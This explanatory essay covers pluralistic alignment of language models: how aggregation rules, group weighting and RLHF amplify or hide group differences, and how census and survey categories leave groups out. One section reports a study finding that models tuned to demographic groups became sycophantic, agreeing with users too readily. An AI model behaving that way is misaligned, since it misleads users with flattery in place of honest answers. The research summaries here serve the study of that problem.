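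Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse a utilitarian rule, which adds up the groups' benefits, an egalitarian rule, which is maximin, and a Nash rule, which multiplies the benefits together. With three groups, the Nash products are 0.056 for approval and 0.144 for rejection. After the merger they are 0.228 and 0.203, so the outcome under this rule also changes, from rejection to approval. Zhong and colleagues estimate each party's preferences separately from choosing a rule. More data can improve those estimates without showing which rule is fair.

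### When more groups cost everyone something

A longer list of groups does not always protect people better. *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (2025), which studies districts served by local offices rather than language models, provides a counterexample. It reports a case study run with seven demographic groups and again with three: Black residents, Asian residents and everyone else.

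The median travel distance of Asian residents rose by 60.9% with seven groups and by 32.9% with three, although the model treated them as a separate group in both runs. The five groups that were merged in the three-group list also travelled less far than under the seven-group list, with increases below 30%. Each additional group adds a constraint, and the solution that satisfied all the constraints closed seven offices with the seven-group list and three with the three-group list. So adding a group can affect people in every other group, and even its own members may not gain on every measure.

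Equal weighting also limits the damage from bad estimates of large groups. This partly explains why equal weights matched national survey answers better than population weights did in the persona system of Wu and colleagues. The system's predictions were less accurate for groups with larger weights, particularly in poorer countries, so population weighting relied most on the system's least accurate predictions. Wu and colleagues don't know why the larger groups had larger errors.

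The population weights were also approximate. The system multiplies separate national figures, so if 20% of a country is over 60 and 10% belongs to some religion, it estimates that 2% belongs to both groups. This estimate is too low if the religion's members are unusually old. The test also provides little evidence about the effect of favouring small groups. The "inverse" rule weights each group by one minus its population share, and with roughly 32 groups per question in each country, nearly all of those weights are close to equal. The rule's error differed from that of equal weighting by about 0.0001.

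### How training enlarges a small difference

Training can greatly enlarge a difference as small as that between 43% and 51%. RLHF penalizes a model for moving away from the original model, with a strength of $\lambda$. If the reward model scores one response $\Delta r$ higher than another, the model with the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of the first response over the second by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$.

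Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a response for or against the policy, and people pick the response they agree with. With population weighting, 55% of picks favour the policy, which gives responses supporting it a reward lead of about 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry formula. The trained model then supports the policy 55% of the time if $\lambda$ is 1 and 88% of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

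With the same weak penalty, weighting the comparisons so that A, B and C count equally gives a model that supports the policy about 6% of the time. Merging B and C raises that to 62%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this concentration on a few highly rated responses "preference collapse". The collapse amplifies majority views already present in the reward. A partial remedy the survey describes is to limit how hard developers optimise against the learned reward. That would make the model less sensitive to the list of groups, but the model would also follow the feedback less closely where people agree.

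### Errors that cancel in the total

The choice of groups also determines which mistakes an evaluation can find. If the model's error for group $g$ is $e_g$, its error for the whole population is

$$\sum_g w_g e_g$$

and this can be zero when none of the separate errors is. In Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses the preferences of two equal groups, the errors are −0.6 and +0.6, so they cancel exactly.

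An evaluator who uses a longer list of groups may find errors that would otherwise be missed. Suppose 70% of A, 40% of B and 20% of C approve of the policy, but a model estimates 70%, 52% and 0%. Its estimates for B and C are wrong, but the errors cancel out when the two groups are merged, because the estimated and true approval rates for the merged group are both 32.5%. An evaluator who had merged B and C would therefore find no error in either of the two remaining groups.

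*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) shows the same thing in a simulation. Two subgroups have opposing preferences over five attributes of a response, and a single Bradley-Terry model learns from their pooled choices. The opposing preferences cancel, so the model learns almost no preference for any attribute. Its mean squared error is 0.008 for the pooled data but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. In another run, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups gradually became more different.

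More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because pooled comparisons look the same whether A, B and C disagree or every group approves at 55%. The position paper therefore recommends that researchers disclose which subgroups their data contain, report results for each one, measure how much the pooled data leave undetermined, and test how much the results depend on the assumed mixture.

Recording who made each comparison is the obvious remedy, but it helps only with the groups listed on the form. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram et al., 2026) shows that rankings of three or more responses can identify hidden types of rater without labels, which choices between two responses cannot do.

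The problem looks milder in real surveys than in these constructed cases. Wu and colleagues used individual survey records to work out how demographic subgroups had answered, then compared those answers with their system's predictions. The average distance was 0.211 for countries and 0.267 for subgroups, where zero is a perfect match. Some errors evidently cancel when the system adds up the groups, but part of the gap may be noise, because small subgroups have few respondents. Accuracy at the two levels was strongly correlated (0.80), so a good national prediction is some evidence of good subgroup predictions.

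### Training for the worst-off group

Maximin came into language-model training in 2024. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first showed that ordinary RLHF already contains an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose one. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns

$$\sum_u \eta_u \, p_u$$

where $p_u$ is the probability that group $u$ prefers a response and $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons. This is population weighting, except that the "population" is whoever supplied the data. A group with 15% of the people and 3% of the comparisons gets a weight of 3%. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how badly the resulting model must serve a group, and the bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

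They tested this with two groups of simulated users, played by GPT-4, who wanted different things from a response. When the groups supplied equal amounts of data, the reward model predicted choices correctly 67% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. When one group supplied ten times as much data, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. If the test data had the same ten-to-one ratio, overall accuracy would be about 69%, close to that of the model trained on balanced data, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the drop for the minority.

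MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then repeatedly adjusts the language model to raise the expected score of whichever group's is lowest. In one test with a simulated majority and minority, GPT-4 judged the resulting model better than the original in 57.5% of comparisons for the majority and 60% for the minority. With ordinary RLHF, those figures were 55.1% and 45.1% when the majority had ten times as much data, and 56% and 52% when the data was balanced. Balancing the data alone therefore produced nearly half of the minority's improvement. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise.

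*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea without a reward model. Its method gives more weight to whichever group's choices the language model currently predicts worst. This minimises the worst-group loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts that group's choices. On synthetic data, this loss was much lower than with ordinary training or simple rebalancing, especially when group sizes were uneven.

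Both methods have difficulty determining which group is worst off. Reward models learn only from differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group has the lowest score. Developers must choose a convention for putting the groups' scores on a common scale, because the comparisons don't provide one.

Losses are easier to compare but can be misleading, because some groups are harder to predict than others. In the policy example, the best possible prediction of an individual's view has a loss of about 0.67 in group B, 0.61 in A and 0.50 in C, because B is the most evenly divided and C the least. If a method minimises only the largest loss, improving its predictions for C does not help once C's loss is below 0.67, so C's loss could stay well above 0.50.

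Small groups' preferences are also harder to learn. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original MaxMin-RLHF experiments, in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly until the minority made up about 20% of the data. The method learns each group's reward model from that group's data alone, and the error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Splitting a group in half therefore raises the error for each half by about 40%. The 20% threshold comes from one simulated task and would probably be lower with a larger dataset.

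This works against the earlier argument for separating B and C. Separating them shows that C's members are worst off, but C has only 15% of the data, which may be too little for the method to learn what they want. Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem by having the groups share part of their reward models, so the method can use all the data to learn what everyone has in common. Their method won up to 20% more comparisons than MaxMin-RLHF.

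### Guarantees for overlapping groups

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) proposes a different standard. It compares each group's average benefit with the most that the group could get from any one fixed mix of answers, which avoids the question of which group is worst off. The ratio of that maximum to the group's actual average benefit is its distortion, a measure taken from Gölz and colleagues, who had applied it to the population as a whole.

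A developer can train on each group separately if the groups don't overlap. But people belong to an age group, a gender and a religion all at once, and each person can receive only one answer at a time. Training separately on every combination would also take a lot of data, since ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations.

The algorithm of Brodkey and colleagues keeps one recommended mix of answers for each group. A woman over 60 receives a blend of the mix for women and the mix for people over 60. When she compares two answers, the algorithm updates both of those mixes and adjusts how much each one counts in the blend. With enough comparisons, every group on the list has a distortion of at most

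$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

where $\beta$ is again how sharply people's choices follow their preferences. The bound is about 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, which means that each group gets at least 92% of its best possible benefit. When $\beta$ is 4 the bound is about 2.07, or only 48%.

No algorithm can guarantee more than this if the groups are unrelated to what people want, as when they are assigned at random. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, the bound approaches 1. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether the groups follow real differences in preference.

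The required number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. A developer can therefore list B, C and the merged group together, each with its own guarantee, so the choice between merging B and C and keeping them apart matters less. People who tick two boxes on a census form can also count fully as members of both groups. Group size is again the limit, because for the same precision, a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons overall as a group with 10%.

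Brodkey and colleagues assume that someone supplies the list of groups before training starts, and that the system knows which groups each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards. They analyze one prompt with a fixed set of answers, assume that $\beta$ is the same for everyone, and put each person's benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 so that they can average them. A group missing from the list gets no guarantee of its own. If the list has only the merged group of B and C, the model could do well for the two together but badly for C.

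The main test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, coffee expertise and working from home. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the method being tested, 1.28 with a method that learns one mix of coffees for everybody, and 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random. The population-wide method was therefore worse for the worst-served group than choosing at random, though it improved the average for the whole population.

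The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved part of the data, and deliberately included some whose tastes differed from the average. This is a fair way to test the algorithm, but the gain may differ in size with an ordinary demographic list. Picking one of four coffees is also far simpler than writing an answer to an open question. In a similar test with six written answers, the corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36, but a language model produced the ratings.

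### Equal training, unequal gains

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* shows that groups don't benefit equally from the same amount of training. It adapts four language models to each of 13 groups by three methods, producing 156 conditioned models. One method only names the group in the prompt. The other two train the model on examples that favour the group's answers. Within each axis, such as gender or income, every group has the same questions and the same number of examples.

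The measure of success was how often the model's preferred answer matched the group's most common answer on about 265 questions not used in training. Every group improved with direct preference optimization, the most effective of the three methods. But Democrats gained 6.1 percentage points more than Republicans, women gained 6.3 more than men, and people who had never married gained 3.6 more than married people. The original models matched men better than women, and training reversed this. They already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. The differences by education and income were too uncertain to show which groups gained more.

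The trained models learned something specific to their groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, agreement with the target group rose from 29% to 41%, while agreement with the other groups fell slightly. Naming the group in the prompt raised agreement with it by only about one percentage point.

Unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, as the researchers say. A group may gain less because its answers were further from the model's starting point, or because its members disagree more with each other. The researchers did not train models on randomly formed groups, which would have helped separate these explanations from an effect of the demographic groups themselves. They also trained each model only once, though the political and gender results went in the same direction in all four models.

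Using only each group's most common answer discards much of the information. In the policy example, A would count as approving and B and C as rejecting, which hides the 30% of A who oppose the policy and the difference between 40% and 20% support. The study also dropped training questions on which all groups along an axis had the same most common answer. That left 939 of 1,065 questions for Democrats and Republicans but only 450 for men and women, whose most common answers matched on the majority of questions. A model trained on those 450 learns how men and women differ but gets no examples of where they agree.

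The study mainly examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users too readily, using seven measures and questions that mostly gave no hint of the user's group. Models adapted to Democrats became more likely to affirm people who described a personal conflict, though in only three of the four base models, while models adapted to Republicans became less likely to do so. The difference may reflect different moral views as much as a different readiness to please.

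The seven measures often changed in opposite directions, so averaging them cancelled out changes, just as averaging over groups did. Nine of the 52 models trained with direct preference optimization would have looked unchanged on a single average score, even though each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure.

### Choosing whose feedback to collect

Developers can also favour some people before training begins, by deciding whom to ask. Human feedback is expensive, so they may collect it for some comparisons and let a language model guess the rest. The guesses are better for some people than for others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose spending the budget where it adds most to a measure of total welfare,

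$$J = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{U_i^{\,\rho}}{\rho}$$

leaving out a constant that they add to each $U_i$. Here $U_i$ is how accurately the training data represent person $i$, $w_i$ is a weight that the developer can raise for a chosen group, and $\rho$ controls how much the worst-represented people matter. When $\rho$ is 1, this is a weighted average. As $\rho$ becomes very negative it approaches maximin, and when $\rho$ is 0 a logarithm takes the place of the power.

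The same formula can therefore cover a range of aggregation rules. In the policy example with population weights, the policy passes when $\rho$ is 1 and fails when $\rho$ is −5. Merging B and C makes it pass when $\rho$ is −5. Ding and colleagues avoid this dependence on group boundaries by applying the formula to individuals, so a group matters only if the developer gives its members extra weight.

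They tested the method on simulated people, with enough budget to reveal the true preference in 20% of comparisons. When they doubled the weight of a target group containing 10% of the people, that group received more than a third of the budget. The accuracy of its data rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but accuracy fell somewhat on average and for the worst-represented people. Setting $\rho$ to −5 reduced the trade-off. The target group gained about 4 points over equal treatment, while the average fell by at most 0.2.

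The trained models differed much less. Across four settings of the weights, average prediction accuracy varied by no more than 0.13 points for people in the training data, for the target group and for the worst-served people. Choosing comparisons with this method instead of at random made a larger difference, at least 0.37 points. The weights may have had little effect because the researchers picked the target group at random. Its members had no distinctive views in common, so extra feedback from them probably taught the model much the same as feedback from anyone else. Using a group with unusual preferences would better test whether extra feedback from one group changes the model.

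## Groups that a classification leaves out

Equal weights, worst-group training and guarantees for overlapping groups can help only the groups that a dataset records. A dataset can leave out a group in at least six ways, some much easier to fix than others.

| How the group goes missing | Example | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| No category exists | Caste in American opinion data | A new question and new respondents |
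| A larger category absorbs it | Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) people in the White category | Other recorded answers, such as ancestry or birthplace |
| It falls into "Other" | American Indians in OpinionQA | The original answers, if somebody kept them |
| Too few members took part | Two Indigenous people among 575 Brazilians in the balanced subset of Community Alignment | More recruitment |
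| Researchers dropped its members | People who lean towards neither US party, in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* | The original survey file |
| The population never included them | Native Americans "not taxed" in early US population counts | A different count |

Software can also drop groups. The persona system of Wu and colleagues uses a language model to remove combinations of attributes that seem unlikely, then scales up the weights of the remaining groups so that they add up to 100%. If the deleted groups made up 4% of the population, every other weight would rise by about 4%, and the total would not reveal the deletion. A language model may find a small religious minority unlikely and remove it.

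People missing from the population count itself are the hardest omission to notice, because the percentages still add up to 100. The Fourteenth Amendment bases each state's seats in Congress on its whole number of persons but excludes Native Americans "not taxed", according to Kiowa County Press' *Trump administration aims to exclude many noncitizens from the census*. The proposed rule for the 2030 census would also leave out asylum seekers and other noncitizens without permanent status, according to ABC News' *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data* (2026). A poll that took its targets from such a count could match those targets perfectly without including any of these people.

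### Middle Eastern and North African Americans

Immigrants from the Middle East could once become US citizens if they counted as white, and some Syrian immigrants went to court to prove that they did. Maghbouleh, Schachter and Flores (2022), in *Middle Eastern and North African Americans may not be perceived ... to be White*, trace the present classification of Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) Americans as white to a 1944 ruling that everyone from the region was white by law. They add that no other country in North America or Europe that collects data on race counts MENA people as white. Small surveys suggest that MENA Americans are poorer and less healthy than other white Americans, but official statistics can't confirm this because they don't count MENA Americans separately.

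Community leaders began asking for a separate Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category in the mid-1990s. During the 1997 review of the federal standard, people could not agree on whom it should include, according to Bentley and Jones (2017), who led the Census Bureau's research on the question. The Bureau had to settle this before it could test a category in 2015. It collected 15 published lists of the region's countries and included the 19 nationalities that appeared on more than half of them. It added 11 ethnic groups and general terms, such as Kurdish, Assyrian and Arab. It also sampled extra people from 12 groups that some respondents might consider MENA, including Armenians, Turks and Somalis.

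Half of the forms had a MENA box. The other half gave Lebanese and Egyptian as examples under White.

| Respondents | Without a MENA box | With a MENA box |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who reported a MENA identity | About 85% under White | Nearly 80% under MENA |
| Iranians | About 80% under White | 85% under MENA |
| Algerians | Over 96% under White | Over 80% under MENA |
| Armenians | About 90% under White | About 70% under White |
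| Somalis | About 98% under Black | 94% under Black |

The test was large, but only 51.9% of the sample responded (Jones and Bentley, 2017, *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity*). It shows clearly that the same people end up in different categories on different forms. It is weaker evidence about where the category's boundary should lie, because the examples printed on the forms hinted at where some groups belonged. Somali, for instance, was listed under Black. The percentages also cover only people who reported a MENA identity somewhere on the form, so they leave out an Egyptian who ticked White and wrote nothing else. In follow-up interviews, some people identified as MENA who hadn't done so on the form, even when it had a MENA box.

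The US Census Bureau's researchers recommended adding a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category, but in 2018 officials rejected it and asked for more testing. Maghbouleh and colleagues couldn't get the Bureau's data, so they repeated the experiment in 2021 with 330 people who had told the recruitment platform Prolific that they were Middle Eastern. Without a MENA box, 80% chose White and 15% chose "some other race". With the box, 88% chose MENA, including 27% who also chose White, and 11% chose White alone.

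The 88% is probably too high for the whole population, because these participants had already identified themselves as Middle Eastern. Prolific's list also had no North African option, so it left out part of the group being studied. Maghbouleh and colleagues therefore recruited another 329 people through a different platform, selecting them by their grandparents' birthplace. This second group's answers varied more, but offering the box again greatly reduced the share who chose only White.

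With both samples combined, 25% of Christians chose only White even when there was a MENA box, compared with 6% of Muslims. So did 5% of the children of immigrants and 25% of later generations. These are small convenience samples, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. If the pattern is real, though, answers from people who tick MENA would include a larger share from Muslims and immigrants' children than answers from everyone with MENA ancestry, and a model trained on them would reflect that difference.

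Maghbouleh and colleagues also had white and Middle Eastern participants each classify ten invented people as MENA, White or Black. Compared with wholly European ancestry, Lebanese and Syrian ancestry raised the chance of a MENA classification by 36 percentage points among white participants and 51 among Middle Eastern ones. Being Muslim instead of Protestant raised it by 8 to 11 points. White participants associated the category only with medium skin tones, while Middle Eastern participants also associated it with light ones. Some people who identify as MENA may therefore look white to strangers.

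The 2020 census had no Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) box, but for the first time it listed Lebanese and Egyptian as examples under White and gave people space there to write in their origins. Most people who wrote in a MENA origin did so under White, followed by "Some Other Race", according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Reporting of Middle Eastern and North African Responses in the 2020 Census* (2024). PBS reported that more than 3.5 million people gave a MENA origin.

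The size of the group depends heavily on the definition. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026, Pew Research Center) gives two estimates for 2024. Counting only people who report MENA ancestry gives 3,095,000. Adding people identified by birthplace, language, family relationship or race gives 5,197,000, or 68% more.

Both estimates have roughly quadrupled since 1980, when they were 810,000 and 1,231,000. Between 2021 and 2024, the narrower one grew by 6% and the broader one by 13%. Part of the difference in growth may come from the method, since Pew used answers about race for 2024 but not for earlier years. The Cato Institute combined ancestry with country of origin and got 3.8 million for 2021, between Pew's 2.9 million and 4.6 million for that year.

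The definitions describe different populations, so more careful counting wouldn't settle which number is right. For example, the broader estimate might include a woman born in Beirut to Armenian parents because of her birthplace, but the narrower one might exclude her because she reports Armenian ancestry.

### "Some Other Race"

Congress requires the census to offer the category "Some Other Race", which the Census Bureau intended for the small number of people who fit no other category. It was the third-largest racial group in 2000 and 2010. By 2020, 49.9 million people were in it, alone or in combination with another race, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *What Updates to OMB's Race/Ethnicity Standards Mean for the Census Bureau*. That was 129% more than in 2010, and more than the 46.9 million people in the Black category.

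The great majority were Hispanic, and many had nothing to add after answering the separate question about Hispanic origin. Bentley and Jones found that some wrote "Hispanic" again under "Some Other Race", while others ticked White and wrote "Hispanic" beside it. On paper forms, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the race question. About 2% skipped it online, where the form prompted people once before letting them continue. When a combined question listed Hispanic beside the races, roughly 70% of Hispanic respondents chose only Hispanic.

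Most people in the "Some Other Race" category had a common name for their identity that the race question didn't offer. In a 2010 experiment, the category fell from as much as 7% of responses with separate questions to under 0.5% with a combined one. Maghbouleh and colleagues found the same effect on a smaller scale, where adding a MENA box reduced the share choosing only "some other race" from 15% to zero.

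Residual categories in AI datasets are hard to interpret because they contain different groups of people. A model steered towards the census's "Some Other Race" would mostly learn the views of Hispanic people. In OpinionQA, "Other" combines multiracial people with American Indians, and in PRISM it combines Indigenous people with Arabs. Developers can't tell these mixtures apart from the label alone, but they can from write-in answers. Many similar write-ins are a good sign that the list needs another category.

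### Peoples without a country on the list

Countries are the most common groups in tests of pluralistic models, and most software takes its country list from the International Organization for Standardization. That list follows United Nations usage. It includes "Palestine, State of" and "Taiwan, Province of China", but not Kosovo or Kurdistan.

Survey organisations don't have to follow it. The World Values Survey has interviewed people in Taiwan for decades and publishes their answers separately from China's. In polls by National Chengchi University in Taipei, more than 60% of people in Taiwan call themselves Taiwanese and not Chinese. A combined sample would almost completely hide them, because Taiwan's 23 million people would make up less than 2% of it.

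Classifying people by country only partly captures Palestinians. Pew has often polled the West Bank and Gaza, so a dataset built on its surveys can include a Palestinian sample. But millions of Palestinians live in Jordan, Lebanon, Israel and elsewhere, and their answers go into those countries' averages. A model that matches answers from the Palestinian territories may therefore misrepresent Palestinian refugees in Lebanon, whose circumstances and legal rights are very different.

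Kurds have no sample of their own. There are perhaps 30 million, mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and they are a minority in all four countries. Turkey has not published a count by mother tongue since its 1965 census. The World Values Survey usually asks which language people speak at home, so a researcher with the individual records could often identify Kurdish speakers. GlobalOpinionQA contains only each country's percentages, so its users cannot. An immigrant from Diyarbakir, a mostly Kurdish city in Turkey, could write "Kurdish" on an American form and count as MENA under the 2015 test's definition, while her sister at home appears in the data only as a resident of Turkey.

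For Indigenous peoples, the problem is often sample size as well as borders. The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and make up perhaps 1% of Norway's population. A typical national sample of 1,000 people there would include about ten Sámi, and researchers couldn't combine them with Sámi respondents in Sweden unless the survey had identified them as Sámi. Maya people are about 40% of Guatemala's population, so they affect its national average, but their answers can't be distinguished in it from those of other Guatemalans. A survey conducted only in Spanish would also miss anyone who doesn't speak it.

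A national survey may also leave out disputed territories. For *Religion in India* (2021), Pew interviewed 29,999 adults and included the territory of Jammu and Kashmir, but did no fieldwork in the Kashmir Valley because of security concerns. The valley is overwhelmingly Muslim and has had an armed separatist movement since 1989. Leaving it out barely changes a national average, but it removes many of the people most likely to disagree about whether they belong to the nation. Polls of Ukraine have also tended to omit Crimea since Russia seized it in 2014. Both omissions are reasonable on grounds of safety and access. Survey organisations normally disclose them in their methodology notes, but AI benchmarks that use the percentages rarely include those notes.

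### Caste

American lists of groups almost never include caste. The Bias Benchmark for QA (Parrish and colleagues, 2022), one of the most widely used tests of stereotyping in language models, covers nine attributes, including age, religion and sexual orientation. It draws on the categories that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission protects, which don't include caste. A model could pass the test and still stereotype Dalits, the communities that other castes once treated as untouchable. The persona system of Wu and colleagues also has no separate caste attribute, although it makes predictions for 131 countries.

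Tests designed for India provide fairly strong evidence of caste stereotyping. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on 105 sentences from an academic dataset. The model could fill the blank in each sentence with "Dalit" or "Brahmin", the name of the traditional priestly caste. GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer in 80 sentences (76%), such as "Brahmin" for a learned man and "Dalit" for a sewage cleaner. The older GPT-4o refused to complete 42% of the sentences, while GPT-5 almost never refused. A forced choice shows what the model associates with each caste, but it may overstate how often stereotypes appear in ordinary use.

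*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a more natural task, writing more than 7,200 stories about weddings and other life events in India, and compared the characters' castes and religions with census figures. Dominant groups appeared far more often than their share of the population would suggest. Prompts that encouraged diversity had limited and inconsistent effects. The comparison with census figures was possible only because the Indian census counts Scheduled Castes, so it can't show which of the uncounted castes the model leaves out.

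*DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on word associations and on scenarios involving people of different castes. The models consistently treated Shudras, the lowest of the four traditional classes, and Dalits less favourably than dominant castes. Another 2025 benchmark, *BharatBBQ*, adapts the American test to India and adds caste. In its tests, bias was often worse in Indian languages than in English.

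These tests show that models reproduce caste stereotypes, but they contain almost nothing about what Dalits want from a chatbot, which pluralistic alignment needs to know. Community Alignment includes Indian raters but groups them by language family, so its data can't show what Dalits want either.

### Why later weighting cannot recover a missing group

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by weighting each group's answers by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If nobody from a group took part, the calculation divides by zero. If members took part but nobody recorded their group, pollsters can't tell whose answers to weight.

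Suppose that MENA people are a fraction $p$ of the White category in a survey, that a share $a_M$ of them approve of some policy, and that a share $a_E$ of the other White respondents approve. The survey reveals only the combined figure

$$a_W = p\,a_M + (1-p)\,a_E$$

If the hidden group's share $p$ is 2.5% and $a_W$ is 69%, then the majority's $a_E$ must be between 68% and 71%, but the hidden group's $a_M$ could be anything from 0% to 100%. Giving White respondents more weight doesn't narrow that range, because it increases the weight of both groups in the same proportion. Collecting ten times as many answers on the same form would only measure the 69% more precisely.

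A statistical method called bridging has the same limit. Federal statisticians have published factors that estimate what proportion of people who gave one answer under the 1997 categories would give each possible answer under the 2024 ones. *Understanding the 2024 OMB Updates to Race and Ethnicity Standards* (English, Marlar and colleagues, 2025) recommends these factors to pollsters who want to follow trends across the change. The factors help estimate how many White respondents would have chosen MENA, but they don't identify which ones. If a researcher treated each White respondent as 97.5% White and 2.5% MENA, the two groups would have the same opinions by construction.

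Answers to other questions can help identify people whom a classification leaves out. Pew could estimate the Middle Eastern and North African (MENA) population back to 1980 because the government had asked about ancestry, birthplace and language. An opinion survey that asked those questions could identify some MENA respondents in the same way, but it would still miss people whose families arrived generations ago and who no longer report MENA ancestry.

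Adding a MENA box to a poll is not enough to weight the group's responses, because weighting also requires a population total. English and colleagues advise pollsters to ask the same question as the source of their totals, but the Census Bureau has dropped its plan to ask the new question in 2027. If 1% of a poll's respondents tick MENA, Pew's narrower population estimate implies a weight of about 0.9, and the broader one implies a weight of about 1.5.

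Removing race from the 2030 census would extend this difficulty to groups that pollsters can now weight easily. Paul Starr, co-editor of The American Prospect, argues that the removal would weaken the benchmarks behind most government and private surveys based on random samples (reported in Grossi, 2026, *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*). He also objects to a proposal to end the reports that large employers file with the government on the race and sex of about 50 million workers.

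### The costs of adding categories

A new category disrupts comparisons with older data. Once MENA people have their own category, the White population will appear to shrink by several million even if nobody's identity has changed. The new category also may not match those of other countries. Canada's census lists "Arab" and "West Asian" separately and puts Iranians in the second group, so a Canadian result for Arabs can't be compared directly with an American result for MENA people. Researchers can reduce these problems by keeping detailed answers such as "Iranian", which anyone can later combine to match older or foreign categories.

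Members of smaller groups are also easier to identify. In a public dataset with two Indigenous Brazilians, age, gender and region might be enough for a colleague or neighbour to recognise one of them and read everything that person told a chatbot. Removing names doesn't prevent this. Developers can publish broader age bands or restrict access to the detailed file, but either precaution makes the data less useful to outside researchers who want to check how a model treats the group.

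Some groups face a greater danger from the state. In 1942 the US Army used Census Bureau figures on where Japanese Americans lived when it forced them from the West Coast into camps. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson later found that in 1943 the Bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. Maghbouleh and colleagues support a MENA category but acknowledge that many MENA Americans fear surveillance if they identify themselves to a government that has restricted immigration from the region.

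However, leaving out the category gives only limited protection. In 2002 and 2003 the Census Bureau gave US border and security officials tables showing where Arab Americans lived, and some tables broke the figures down by postal code. The Bureau had this data without a MENA box because the 2000 census had asked a sample of households about ancestry. Leaving the box off the main form therefore kept MENA people out of most civil rights and health statistics, but it didn't stop officials from getting data on where Arab Americans lived.

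Naming a group can also draw unwelcome attention to it. When California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 to ban caste discrimination explicitly, the Hindu American Foundation objected that it would single out Hindus and South Asians for suspicion. Dalit organisations replied that without the word "caste" in the law, victims would struggle to have their complaints recognised. The governor vetoed the bill, saying existing law already covered such discrimination. Rutgers' *Research points to "cycle of exclusion and discrimination"* describes a study suggesting that public awareness of discrimination against MENA Americans may lead to more of it. If so, researchers have reason to present their results carefully, though hardly to stop measuring discrimination.

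The risk depends on what a project needs to record. A test for caste stereotypes can use invented people, so nobody has to disclose their caste, and developers have little excuse for leaving the test out. To learn what Dalits want from a chatbot, however, a project has to ask people who identify as Dalit and store their answers. Many Indians use a surname that doesn't reveal their caste to avoid discrimination by employers and landlords. They would have good reason to refuse to take part unless the project could keep their caste from the company that employs them as raters.

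## Small groups where several categories intersect

A dataset can record every group on its list and still miss a harm to people who belong to two of them. In a well-known example, five Black women sued General Motors in the 1970s. The company had hired no Black women before 1964. During a later recession, it laid off workers by seniority, and every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job.

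*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), the paper that introduced the term "intersectionality", describes how the trial court split the women's claim into separate claims of sex and race discrimination. The court saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another race case against the company. The women objected that they were suing specifically as Black women, but the court would not recognise such a class because it feared new protected groups "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

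An invented company shows how the harm can disappear. It has 1,000 workers and lays off 120 of them.

| Laid off | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94 of 710 | 14 of 190 | 108 of 900 (12%) |
| Black | 2 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| All | 96 of 800 (12%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

The job-loss rate is 12% for men, women, white workers and Black workers, so neither a report by sex nor a report by race shows any difference. Yet every Black woman has lost her job. This exact match is contrived, because it requires white women and Black men to lose their jobs less often than average. If everyone except the Black women faced the same 11% rate, the rates would be 16% for women and 20% for Black workers. Those gaps would attract attention, but nobody could tell from them that every Black woman had lost her job.

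Crenshaw also argues that Black women's combined experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism, so adding an average effect for women to an average effect for Black people would still misdescribe them. She points out that white men who sue for "reverse discrimination" usually combine race and sex too, and that she found no court that had rejected their claims for that reason.

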